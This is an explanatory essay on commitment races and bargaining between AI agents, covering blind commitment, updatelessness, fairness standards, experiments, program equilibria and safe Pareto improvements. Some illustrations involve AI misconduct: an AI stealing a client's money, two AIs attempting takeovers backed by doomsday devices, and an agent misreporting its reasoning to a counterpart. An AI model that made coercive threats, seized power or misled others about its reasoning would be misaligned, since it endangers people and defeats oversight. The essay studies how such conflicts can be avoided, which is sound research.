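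Staying blind also made collisions less common in this experiment. When B looked in the visible version, pairs agreed in only 76% of encounters. This benefit depended on the prize having an obvious even split and on A knowing, before making a demand, that B was blind. In a race, both agents may commit without knowing whether the other has looked, and they may disagree about which split is fair. People may also learn more slowly in more complicated settings. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with a market experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which many participants waited even though committing early was the best choice whatever the other player did.

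### When looking means running a copy

An AI system might look at another by simulating it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player can give up some utility to learn what the other will do. It assumes that the simulated player can't tell that this has happened, or can't react to it. Even so, the ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it.

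In one of their games, the first player chooses up or down and the second chooses left or right. The first player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the second player always does better by choosing left, so the first player chooses down and gets 2. If the first player is certain to simulate the second and choose its best response, the second player can choose right, knowing that the first will respond with up, and get 2 instead of 1. The first player's payoff then falls to 1.

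If the first player can simulate but doesn't have to, the original outcome also remains an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the second player expects no simulation and chooses left, so simulating would tell the first player nothing new. The harm comes from being expected to simulate, so a habit of always simulating could put an agent at a disadvantage even if nobody ever observes it doing so.

Looking can help both sides when a lack of trust prevents a deal. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a client with $100,000 who could let a company's AI manage it for a $50,000 profit, split equally. The company could also have its AI steal the money, so the client refuses. If the client can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which the AI is honest 93% of the time. The client then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. An agent deciding whether to look needs to know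 whether the main danger is betrayal or a dispute over shares.

### Learning about the other side by thinking

Bob may find it harder to avoid thinking about Alice than to stay away from a server. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a trade-off between learning and keeping a strategic position. If Bob's action depends on what he learns about Alice, he can respond better to what she does, but she can also influence him by becoming the kind of agent he would yield to. As in Kokotajlo's argument, even a rough guess about her reasoning might weaken his position.

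Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness protects an agent from this. An updateless agent responds to any discovery as its earlier self would have wanted, so it doesn't need to stay ignorant unless somebody would punish it specifically for learning. Yudkowsky holds that nobody should be able to gain by doing that.

DiGiovanni's Alice gains by demanding more from Bob because he looked, which seems to be a counterexample, but she gains only if he then gives way. Suppose Bob has decided to hold out for 50 whatever he reads, and Alice knows this. A higher demand would only cause a collision, so he can look without making her more aggressive. But looking no longer protects him. If he finds that she has already committed to 60, he still holds out for 50 and they collide, just as they would have if he had never looked.

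Soto agreed that updateless agents don't need to avoid learning facts. However, they must decide in advance which facts their actions will depend on, and the best choice depends on what they believe when they decide. Two updateless agents with different beliefs may therefore choose policies that clash. An agent also can't learn everything and then ignore whatever would weaken its position, because what it chose to ignore would depend on what it had learned.

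DiGiovanni similarly argued in 2023 that if two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. Updatelessness can still prevent some mistakes. For instance, an agent that committed before thinking of another impartial way to divide a resource could adopt it later, if its earlier self would have approved.

Another participant in the discussion argued that updateless agents should never get into commitment races. Suppose such an agent learns that the other driver in Chicken has committed to going straight. It would sometimes go straight too, just often enough that the other driver would have done better by coordinating. If winning is worth 1, coordinating 0, and a crash -10, going straight one time in 11 removes the gain from bullying. This should discourage drivers who expect it. Against a driver who has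 already committed, the agent loses about 1.8 on average, compared with 1 if it always swerved.

Soto questioned why an agent would accept that loss once it could no longer change the other's decision, unless it cared about fairness itself or about how it would have fared in other circumstances. The other driver might also have committed to punish anyone whose idea of fairness differed too much from its own. Whether the policy works therefore depends on what each side believed before it learned anything.

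Another proposal was that agents should freely use whatever they work out by reasoning and be updateless only about what they observe. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking. Soto worried that some agents, especially those that had made commitments early, might still exploit agents that followed this rule. But Soto also thought it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe, given the values and habits of thought that agents would actually have. If so, the trade-off exists but would rarely cause trouble.

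### Lee's proposal to commit before simulating

Lee's essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* accepts that learning about a counterpart before committing is dangerous, but argues that agents don't need to hurry because of it. An agent can take as long as it likes to choose a demand, as long as it does so before it simulates the other side and before it has done so much computing that nobody else could simulate it and find out what it decided. Lee expected agents to easily avoid simulating an intelligent counterpart by accident, because such a counterpart is the product of a long and complicated history.

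Both agents would still be committing blindly, but Lee thought that superintelligent agents would choose nearly compatible demands. To limit the damage from small errors, each would follow a rule for punishing an excessive demand. If both commit to 51% of a pie, each takes 50%, then destroys whatever the other holds above 49%. Each also destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose only a little when their demands overlap slightly.

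If both agents demanded 60% and followed the same rule, each would get 20%. This is much better than nothing, but it makes blind demands less risky. If an agent can get 40% by looking first, a blind demand for 60% would break even by succeeding half the time, rather than two thirds of the time.

Lee soon became less confident, at first because an agent might accidentally imagine its counterpart too accurately. Lee then found a more serious flaw. Suppose an agent adds one exception to its commitment. It will give in to a counterpart that locked itself into an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. This improves the agent's results against such counterparts, and it seems safe because the exception excludes anyone who made an ultimatum to exploit it.

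But if agents adopt this exception, an agent benefits from committing before it knows that doing so would work. Ignorance becomes an advantage again, and agents may go back to racing to commit.

Lee considered a possible solution, based on a reader's argument that refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to make it. The refusal must somehow influence an agent that knows very little about its counterpart if it is to discourage that agent. Lee first thought this was impossible, then suggested that even a complex mind may decide by reasoning simple enough for a simpler mind to anticipate. Lee remained unsure whether this was enough for races to end fairly.

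### What an agent would have to detect

These arguments all depend on what Alice can find out about how Bob made his decision. A trusted server could record whether Bob read her program there, but that record couldn't rule out that he learned about it somewhere else or sent another agent to look. To benefit from staying ignorant of her program, Bob has to convince Alice that he didn't learn about it from any source.

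It would be harder still for Alice to tell whether Bob had thought about her. Soto, however, describes an agent that decides not to simulate its counterpart because the counterpart would probably notice, either from the agent's code or by roughly simulating it in turn. Research on language models suggests that this kind of thinking can leave traces. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that probes, which are tools for reading information from a model's internal activity, recovered opponents' strategies much more accurately than the models' own statements did. Alice might therefore detect Bob's thoughts about her if she had access to his internal workings, even if he gave a misleading account of those thoughts. Bob might grant her that access to prove that he hadn't thought about her.

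But detecting a thought doesn't show that it affected a decision. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models often worked out a negotiating partner's preferences early and accurately, but didn't consistently use this knowledge to get a better deal. DiGiovanni points out that if Alice could detect whether Bob's choice depended on hers, she would do better to base her demand on that than on whether he looked.

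*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that when language models bargained, the side that didn't know the other's walk-away price did better. The uninformed agents gained because they opened more aggressively and the informed agents conceded more, not because their counterparts rewarded them for choosing to stay ignorant.

A more direct test would repeat Poulsen's experiment with AI agents while varying how reliably Alice can tell that Bob has looked. Suppose she demands 60 when she catches him looking and 50 otherwise, and he accepts. For Bob to do as well by demanding 60 blindly, that demand has to succeed five times in six if she never catches him looking, three times in four if she catches him half the time, and two times in three if she always does. When Alice can't detect looking, Bob may still want to commit first, but he has no reason to avoid checking whether she has already committed.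 The case for blind commitment therefore depends on whether advanced agents can detect that a counterpart has looked at their commitments or worked them out by thinking.

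## Whether capable bargainers would agree on a fair split

Committing blindly does no harm if both sides commit to the same division. If capable agents all arrived at one standard of fairness, they might still be under pressure to commit quickly, but most conflicts between their commitments would disappear. Such agreement depends partly on whether a single standard exists.

### Three standards of fairness

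Suppose two AIs, A and B, have to share 100 hours of computing time, and B can use at most 50. Each hour is worth 1 to the AI that uses it, and without a deal neither gets anything. On a graph with A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the boundary of the possible payoffs runs from (0, 50) to (50, 50) and then down to (100, 0).

The two AIs in Kokotajlo's story took their standards from different bargaining solutions, rules that pick one division from the feasible ones. In the formulas below, x and y are the payoffs of A and B, x₀ and y₀ are their disagreement payoffs, and X and Y are the most each could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement would.

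- The Nash solution maximizes the product (x − x₀)(y − y₀).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best division for which (x − x₀)/(X − x₀) = (y − y₀)/(Y − y₀), so each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.
- The egalitarian solution makes the smaller of the two gains, x − x₀ and y − y₀, as large as possible. It is the equal-weights case of the Kalai solution that Dutta derived from the costs of backing down.

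In the computing example, the Nash solution gives each side 50, so the product of their gains is 2,500. Moving to 60 and 40 would lower the product to 2,400. The egalitarian solution also gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each side two thirds of the most it could gain. That maximum is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3.

If A insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky and B insists on Nash, their demands add up to 116.7 hours and collide, even though each demand is fair under a respectable theory. If they swapped standards, they would ask for 50 and 33.3 hours, leaving 16.7 unused. Different standards therefore cause a collision only when each side holds the one that favors it. If each agent picked one of these two standards at random, they would collide a quarter of the time.

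Each standard gives up something attractive, so more careful thought might not settle which is right. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares the solutions by the axioms they satisfy. All three are impartial between the players, and none leaves unclaimed gains that would help one side without hurting the other, but they differ on the remaining axioms.

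| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring one side's payoffs in different units changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing options that nobody would have chosen changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Better options never make anyone worse off | No | Partly | Yes |

To see why the second axiom matters, suppose B could use all 100 hours. All three solutions would then give each side 50. Limiting B to 50 hours again removes only divisions that nobody was proposing, so the Nash solution doesn't change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves in A's favor, on the view that someone who can use only half of a resource has a weaker claim to half of it. Both views are reasonable. The same example explains the "partly" in the table. Removing B's limit makes no option worse, but A drops from 66.7 to 50 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it protects only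 the side whose options improve.

The Nash solution can leave a side with less even when that side's options improve. Suppose the best deals, with A's payoff listed first, run in straight lines from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0). The Nash solution then gives each side 75. If the options improve so that the best deals run in a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70), B can get at least as much as before for any given payoff to A. But the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), so B loses 5.

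The egalitarian solution depends on the units. If the AIs measure their payoffs in money and each hour earns B twice as much as it earns A, equal gains require 66.7 hours for A and 33.3 for B. The change of unit alone makes the egalitarian solution agree with Kalai–Smorodinsky instead of Nash.

### The case for convergence

Yudkowsky's reply to Kokotajlo doesn't depend on which of these standards is chosen. It uses the Ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of $10 and the other accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair. If the other player threatened to reject anything less than $6, he would offer $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get just under $5 on average, so making the threat, however early, would be no better than asking for $5.

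If the fair share is 50 out of 100, the same policy accepts a larger demand D with probability just under 50/D. This also limits the losses from honest disagreement. A player who thinks it deserves 60 would miss a deal about one time in six. In the computing example, A's demand for 66.7 would fail about one time in four.

Yudkowsky expected the right version of this reasoning to apply to other cases. He had developed his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational minds that knew all about each other would have to betray each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended the same suspicion toward the idea that whoever commits first gets $9 and leaves the other $1.

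Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He had said that races arise between narrow consequentialists, and an agent that follows Yudkowsky's policy isn't one. But he worried that developers might build an agent that gives the best response to whatever others do, because that is how an expert would probably explain rationality. An AI might also pick up this approach early in its development, or learn it because it works well in most settings. By the time it could adopt something better, it might already be caught in a race.

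Another participant, who had devised updateless decision theory, doubted that a good solution exists even in principle. They had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer to one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't resolve a basic structural problem. He had been describing properties a solution should have.

Kokotajlo later gave reasons for optimism. Threatening others is a poor strategy if many of them have defenses against exploitation, and most agents, whether evolved or trained, will probably start out with some. An AI could also put off thinking about hostile counterparts until it had worked out good norms for bargaining. He still thought the risk was unacceptably high.

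DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. In a symmetric dispute, all the standards in the table give an even split. That split can also serve as a focal point, an outcome that each side chooses because it expects the other to find it obvious.

### Why rational agents might still disagree

DiGiovanni objects that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a misleading guide. Both prisoners prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, so they need only a way to reach an outcome they already agree on. In a dispute over shares, the bargainers disagree about which outcome to aim for, and being able to enforce agreements doesn't resolve that.

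Yudkowsky's policy discourages large demands only if the other side takes it into account. An agent that follows the policy doesn't change its notion of fairness to suit its counterpart, because that would make it exploitable. But the counterpart may refuse to change its own for the same reason. If it has already committed to demanding 60, a policy that makes that demand unprofitable on average can no longer deter it.

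The two sides might still avoid this if they reasoned the same way. If A knew that B would reason exactly as A does, A's choice of a standard would in effect be a choice for both. Neither could gain by picking a more selfish standard, since the other would do so too. Two copies of one system might be in this position.

DiGiovanni doubts that this extends to capable agents in general. Agreeing on an ideal decision theory isn't enough, because agents also have to model the dispute, decide which evidence matters, and approximate calculations they can't carry out exactly. They may also have different evidence when they commit. The best way to bargain also depends on who else is bargaining. An agent whose early counterparts usually gave in would learn different habits from one whose counterparts usually stood firm, and each agent's habits could suit the counterparts it learned from.

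If rational agents fall into clusters, as DiGiovanni expects, most encounters may not be safe even if most agents reason the same way. Suppose 60% of agents belong to one cluster, 30% to another and 10% to a third. Two agents drawn at random would belong to the same cluster only 46% of the time. Agents from different clusters could still make compatible demands, but they couldn't count on it.

Game theorists usually assume that players reach an equilibrium, which rules out collisions between players who would rather have given way. But rationality alone doesn't justify this assumption. In the Nash demand game, for example, A might demand 60 because it expects B to demand 40, which makes sense if A thinks B expects A to demand 60. Meanwhile, B might demand 60 because it expects A to demand 40, for the same kind of reason. Both reason correctly from beliefs that rationality doesn't rule out,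 but their demands total more than the 100 available, so neither gets anything.

The economist David Pearce pointed out in 1984 that imagining oneself in the other player's position reveals that player's choice only if there is a single rational choice, and that the usual argument for equilibrium assumes there is. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argued in 1995 that the players would also need common knowledge of each other's beliefs about what they will do, which she thought implausible. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed treating other agents' actions as uncertain facts about the world, like the weather, on which an agent can have better or worse evidence.

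Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, however, proved in 1993 that rational players can learn to play an equilibrium if they keep playing the same game and their initial beliefs don't rule out what the others are doing. Agents that bargained often over similar things might therefore learn to make compatible demands. The result is less reassuring for a single dispute with very high stakes. Even agents that reached an equilibrium might not reach a fair one, since a 70-30 split is also an equilibrium.

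### AI agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents separately learn to cooperate and then meet. One of their games was a repeated, lopsided version of a standard coordination game, in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert and gain only if they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2.

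Bach gives the larger total payoff, and Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between them gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, the split that both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions recommend. An impartial agent could therefore defend any of the three options.

The researchers used two learning methods. In the first, each learner considers how its own behavior will change what the other learns. The second is a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates according to a given standard of fairness and punishes a partner it catches defecting. They compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. In games with only one cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In lopsided bargaining games, agents trained separately did slightly worse than agents trained together if they used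 the same standard of fairness, and much worse if their standards differed.

Agents trained by the first method had no explicit standard of fairness, but different training runs still settled on different outcomes. In a more complicated game, where players collected coins on a grid, some tit-for-tat agents mistook a partner's different standard for defection and punished it. This is a small-scale version of Kokotajlo's story about two AIs with incompatible definitions of bullying.

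These were simple agents that couldn't discuss their standards, and the researchers chose the games to make disagreement possible. The results show that learning to cooperate isn't enough to produce a shared norm, but they provide little evidence of how often the standards of today's AI systems differ. Language models learn from much of the same human writing, which may bring their standards closer together.

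Stastny and colleagues also built tit-for-tat agents that accept several standards. When such an agent sees its partner following a different standard that it also accepts, it picks again at random instead of punishing. The agents failed to coordinate only when they shared no acceptable standard.

But an inflexible partner can exploit this flexibility, because an agent that accepts either of two standards will follow the one its partner insists on. In the concert game, suppose that two flexible players average 3 and 1.5, and that a flexible player always gives in to an inflexible one. Against a flexible partner, the player who prefers Bach gets 4 instead of 3 by being inflexible, and the other player gets 2 instead of 1.5. If both are inflexible, they get nothing. This is Chicken again, with standards of fairness in place of demands. In its mixed equilibrium, each player is inflexible a third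 of the time, so both get nothing in one encounter out of nine.

### What people do with binding demands

People have settled on a common standard in experiments where theory predicted extreme demands. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 participants in Jena bargained in pairs over 12 euros. Player A proposed a division, and if the pair failed to agree, A got 2 euros and B got nothing. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and had a new partner each round.

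In the basic version, B set a minimum acceptable offer without A seeing it. In a second, B announced a binding minimum before A made a proposal. In a third, both players bound themselves to minimum shares at the same time and then learned what the other had done. If players cared only about money, A should take everything in the basic version, but when B can commit, B should demand 10 and leave A with 2.

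No one in B's role demanded 10. When B could commit, the demands averaged about 6.4 euros. When both players could commit, almost everyone eventually demanded 5 or 6, although A had nothing to gain by committing. By the last rounds, pairs in both commitment versions were getting almost all the available money. Compared with the basic version, their agreement rates were 21 percentage points higher when only B could commit and 26 points higher when both could.

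The participants agreed more often with practice. When both players could commit, the agreement rate rose by an estimated 1.8 percentage points per round, which suggests that roughly a quarter of pairs failed to agree at the start. AI systems in a single high-stakes dispute would not have practiced with each other, though they might have bargained with similar systems before.

Most participants split the 12 euros equally, even though A would get 2 euros without a deal and B would get nothing. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all equally split the 10 euros gained by agreeing, which gives A 7 euros and B 5. The participants seem to have coordinated on a conspicuous number instead. If A had insisted on the 7 euros these solutions give and B had demanded 6, their demands would have exceeded the 12 euros available.

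Chlaß and Miettinen contrast their study with an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders chose both a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the commitment credible, but many responders chose smaller penalties. Proposers could commit too, but responders who learned about the proposer's commitment before making their own didn't commit any differently. In Chlaß and Miettinen's study, however, responders demanded about a third of a euro less when proposers could also commit. People's willingness to moderate their demands may therefore depend on details of the setting, and an experiment with an obvious even split gives them an easy way to avoid conflict.

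Agreeing on a fair split is less reliable when the players' positions are clearly unequal. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had 176 participants in Aberdeen bargain over £10. The participants first earned their disagreement payoffs by converting letters into numbers, and some had a harder version of the task. Half then played the Nash demand game, and the rest had two minutes to exchange offers.

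In the demand game, only 61.8% of pairs made compatible demands. In Poulsen's symmetric experiment, 93% of blind players and their partners did so, though the two studies differed in other ways. Without a deal, the player with the better fallback would have received 43% of the money on average, and the other player 25%. Splitting the gains from a deal equally would have given them 59% and 41%, but they demanded 56% and 48%. The stronger players asked for much of the extra share above half that an equal split of the gains would have given them, while the weaker players stayed close to half, so the average demands added up to more than 100%.

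In the demand game, 53.8% of agreements were even splits when neither player's fallback was worth more than half of the money. That share fell to 5.3% when one player's fallback was worth more than half, because that player would have lost money by accepting an even split. Pairs that could exchange offers reached agreement 80% of the time and took more account of their fallbacks. Disputes between AIs over computing power or a successor's goals will often be lopsided, and agents that commit blindly can't exchange offers first, so the Aberdeen results are a better guide to such disputes than a symmetric split of money.

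### How much disagreement graded penalties can absorb

Agents with different standards of fairness could still avoid disaster if a small disagreement made them only slightly worse off. Yudkowsky proposed a way to do this in an earlier essay, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose two agents would get 8 each without a deal. One thinks 12 each is fair, and the other thinks 11 and 13 is fair. They could settle for 10 and 11. Both get less than they would under either standard, so neither gains from holding its own view, but both get more than 8.

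The essay assumes that each agent has some notion of a fair division. Yudkowsky acknowledged that there is no canonical way to divide utility evenly, because utility has no natural unit.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a compromise that wastes less, in which each side gets the share that the other considers fair for it. In this example, they would get 11 and 12. But an agent's claim then affects only what its counterpart gets, so the agent loses nothing by exaggerating. Other participants pointed out that a slightly spiteful agent would exaggerate as much as it could.

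Lee's penalty rule, under which two demands for 51 leave each side with 47, is a stricter version of this idea. Suppose the two sides demand a and b, and the demands overlap by v = a + b − 100. Each side cuts the other down to what its own demand leaves, then destroys a further k points for every point by which its own final share falls short. Lee set k at 0.5. If the final shares are s and t, then

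s = (100 − b) − k(b − t) and t = (100 − a) − k(a − s).

The solution is

s = a − v/(1 − k) and t = b − v/(1 − k).

At Lee's rate, each side therefore gets its own demand minus twice the overlap. If both demand the same amount D, each gets 200 − 3D, which falls to zero when D reaches 66.7. In the computing example, if A demanded 66.7 and B demanded 50, they would get 33.3 and 16.7. They would destroy half of the resource, rather than all of it as in an ordinary collision.

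A lower penalty rate would destroy less but make exaggeration more tempting. Suppose the fair share is 50 and A considers demanding one point more. If B gives way, A gains a point. If B insists on 50, A loses k/(1 − k) points. A gains on average from the larger demand whenever the chance that B gives way is greater than k.

| Penalty rate (k) | Each side keeps if both demand 55 | Each side keeps if both demand 60 | Exaggerating pays if the chance of B giving way is above |
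|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 40 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 43.9 | 37.8 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 35 | 20 | 50% |

The top row is Armstrong's compromise. Yudkowsky's objection, given in the last column, was that even a few agents that give way would tempt everyone else to adopt more selfish standards, and large amounts would go to waste when two agents with those standards met. If only a few agents give way, a low rate is enough to prevent this, and little is lost in honest disagreements.

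But agents might not adopt such a rule. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that is confident its counterpart will back down if the alternative is a full conflict. Agreeing to soften the conflict would make it safer for the counterpart to demand more, so the AI refuses. The counterpart could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded otherwise. Lee's rule also requires that both sides can measure and destroy a resource in exact amounts, and that they will stop at the agreed point.

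### Measuring the spread

Whether different standards would lead to disaster depends on how far apart they are. Suppose independently built agents make demands that are compatible on average, but each demand varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, the demands will overlap in half of all encounters. On average, the agents would lose half of the resource if any overlap destroyed all of it, about 8.5% under Lee's rule, and about 3.4% with a penalty rate of 0.1.

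A bias toward convenient standards would be worse than random variation. If each side always demanded 5 points too much, their demands would overlap by 10 points. Lee's rule would then destroy 30% of the resource, and a rate of 0.1 would destroy about 12%.

Researchers could measure both by having agents from different developers make binding, blind choices. The disputes would need to be lopsided, with unequal fallbacks, limits on what one side can use, and payoffs in different units, because the main standards all agree in a symmetric game such as the Nash demand game. Each agent should play both sides of every dispute, which would show whether it applies one standard consistently, such as Kalai–Smorodinsky, or is biased toward whichever standard favors it.

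The researchers would also need to know how often agents give way when they see an excessive demand, since the penalty rate has to be higher than that frequency. If 10% of agents gave way and the average overlap, counting compatible demands as zero, was 3 points, a rate just above 0.1 would keep losses to about 4% of the resource. If 40% gave way and the average overlap was 15 points, the rate would have to be above 0.4, and losses would rise to about 35%.

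## Whether conditional commitments prevent collisions

Agents with different standards of fairness could still avoid a collision if each one's commitment took account of the other's. But it is hard to write such a commitment without encouraging the counterpart to demand more.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study conditional commitments in program games, where each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program takes the other player's source code as input and returns an action. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

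This program also defects against a friendly program that differs from it by one character. A more flexible program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs may simulate each other's simulations, but the chain stops when one of the copies cooperates outright. If the probability is 5%, the chain lasts about 20 steps on average.

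Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium in 2004 as a pair of programs where neither player gains by changing only their own program. Players can always submit programs that ignore their input, so the equilibria of the original game, including the uneven splits in the Nash demand game, remain equilibria of the program game, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) conclude more generally in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that commitments of this kind can support almost any efficient deal, but two players may be unable to agree on one if they disagree about what would happen without it. In Chicken, for example, a driver who expects to win has no reason to accept a coin toss to decide who swerves.

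### Why yielding programs do badly

Suppose Alice's program demands 60 out of 100 but takes whatever is left if Bob has committed to an incompatible demand. If Bob has committed to 60, Alice takes 40 and they avoid a collision. But a Bob who expects Alice to use such a program can commit to 99 and leave her with 1.

Alice could limit her losses by never going below 40, but Bob can still get 60 from her by submitting a fixed demand for 60. Alice can do the same to him if his program yields. Assuming that two yielding programs both drop to 40 and leave 20 unused, a program that yields gets 40 against either a fixed demand or another yielding program. The choice between yielding and a fixed demand is therefore the same as Bob's earlier choice between looking first and committing blindly, and a fixed demand is better when the other player is more than two thirds likely to yield.

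*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how two players can fail to coordinate for this reason. Two AI assistants, players 1 and 2, each choose one of three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different times, both get nothing.

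Each player can submit a program that insists on its player's favorite time unless the other program's code reads exactly "always" followed by the other player's favorite, in which case it yields. A player who expects this yielding program can exploit it by submitting the "always" program. The "always" program earns 3 against a yielding program and 0 against another "always" program. The yielding program earns 1 against an "always" program and 0 against another yielding program, because neither recognizes the other as fixed, so both insist. Submitting "always" is therefore better if the chance that the other player submits the yielding program is above one in four. If both players believe it is, both submit "always" and they don't meet.

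### Renegotiation without yielding

A renegotiation program keeps its original demand and tries only to replace the outcome of a failed negotiation with something better for both sides. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs, A and B, negotiating over the values of a successor. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. A's original policy is to demand a 50% share whatever happens. B's is to demand 80% and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130%, so B would trigger the device.

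Now suppose both turn their policies into renegotiation programs and submit them to a server. The programs then work as follows.

1. Each program checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, the program simply follows its original policy.
2. If both are renegotiation programs, each works out what the two original policies would do against each other. Here they would demand 50% and 80%, and B would trigger the device.
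3. Each program proposes an outcome that both sides prefer to this one. In the example, both propose that the two AIs attempt their takeovers without doomsday devices.
4. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. If they don't, the original outcome stands.

A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. They also still end up in conflict, but without the device.

B might try to exploit A's willingness to renegotiate by adding a clause that demands 90% from any program that renegotiates. This fails because A's program renegotiates only with programs that treat it the same way they would treat A's original policy. B's program would demand 80% from the original policy and 90% from the new one, so A's program does not renegotiate. A's demand remains 50%, and B is left with the outcome in which it triggers the device. A yielding program would have given B the extra 10%.

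Renegotiation programs are one way to make a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the concept for people who send representatives to bargain for them. The people jointly change their representatives' instructions, without having to predict how the representatives will play.

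For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery in which each country's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, country A would win the war 70% of the time, and each side would lose 30 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to A and nothing to B, while the lottery is worth 70 to A and 30 to B. Both countries gain without agreeing on who deserves the territory, though they must agree on A's chance of winning.

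### What each side can guarantee itself

A renegotiation program can fail if the two sides propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore designed programs that specify a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. If they don't overlap, the original outcome stands.

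Their main result concerns what each player should put in its set. In the meeting example, the possible payoffs form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3), with player 1's payoff listed first. The efficient outcomes lie on the edge between (3, 1) and (1, 3). Each player's lowest payoff on that edge is 1, which it gets by fully conceding to the other. The point (1, 1), where both get this minimum, is called the Pareto meet minimum.

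If the players choose different times, they start at (0, 0). Player 1 can safely add every outcome on the horizontal line from (1, 1) to (3, 1), because none of these gives player 2 more than it would get by conceding. Player 2 can add the vertical line from (1, 1) to (1, 3) for the same reason. The two lines meet at (1, 1), so if both players add their lines, each is guaranteed at least 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a player always does at least as well in expectation by adding its line. The players don't have to predict each other correctly or share a standard of fairness. Each program does have to react to the other's set, because a player might want to offer (1, 1) only to counterparts that would accept nothing better for that player. A player may also be indifferent to adding the extra outcomes, in which case the proof assumes that it adds them.

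How much this guarantee is worth depends on how bad a collision is. The table applies it to some examples.

| Dispute | Payoffs after a collision | Guaranteed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting times | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken, with −10 for a crash and −1 for swerving alone | −10, −10 | −1, −1 |
| Dividing 100, with nothing for either side after a collision | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Dividing 100, with a war that costs each side 60 | −60, −60 | 0, 0 |
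| Sharing 100 hours of computing time, of which B can use only 50 | 0, 0 | 50, 0 |
| The territory worth 100, with a war that costs each side 30 | 40, 0 | 40, 0 |

The guarantee adds nothing in the ordinary demand game, because full concession already leaves a player with nothing. In the computing example, A gets the 50 hours that B couldn't have used. The war over territory goes ahead, because neither country does worse by fighting than by surrendering. The guarantee is most valuable in conflicts that are worse for both sides than surrender. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of mutually assured destruction, which the programs would avoid if both sides preferred yielding to annihilation.

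Yudkowsky's earlier proposal for agents with different ideas of fairness also secures this minimum when everyone follows it. Macé and colleagues point out that he didn't prove each agent would choose to follow it. They also note that the minimum is the most anyone can guarantee in general, because some beliefs satisfy all the assumptions but give a player no reason to use a program that secures more.

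### The assumptions

The result assumes that the agents commit simultaneously. Macé and colleagues explain that this is a condition on what the agents believe, and that their programs may still react to each other. Each agent must either think that its choice of program provides almost no evidence about the other's choice, or ignore any evidence it provides. Two copies of the same system might instead treat their own choices as evidence about each other's, and take that evidence into account when choosing.

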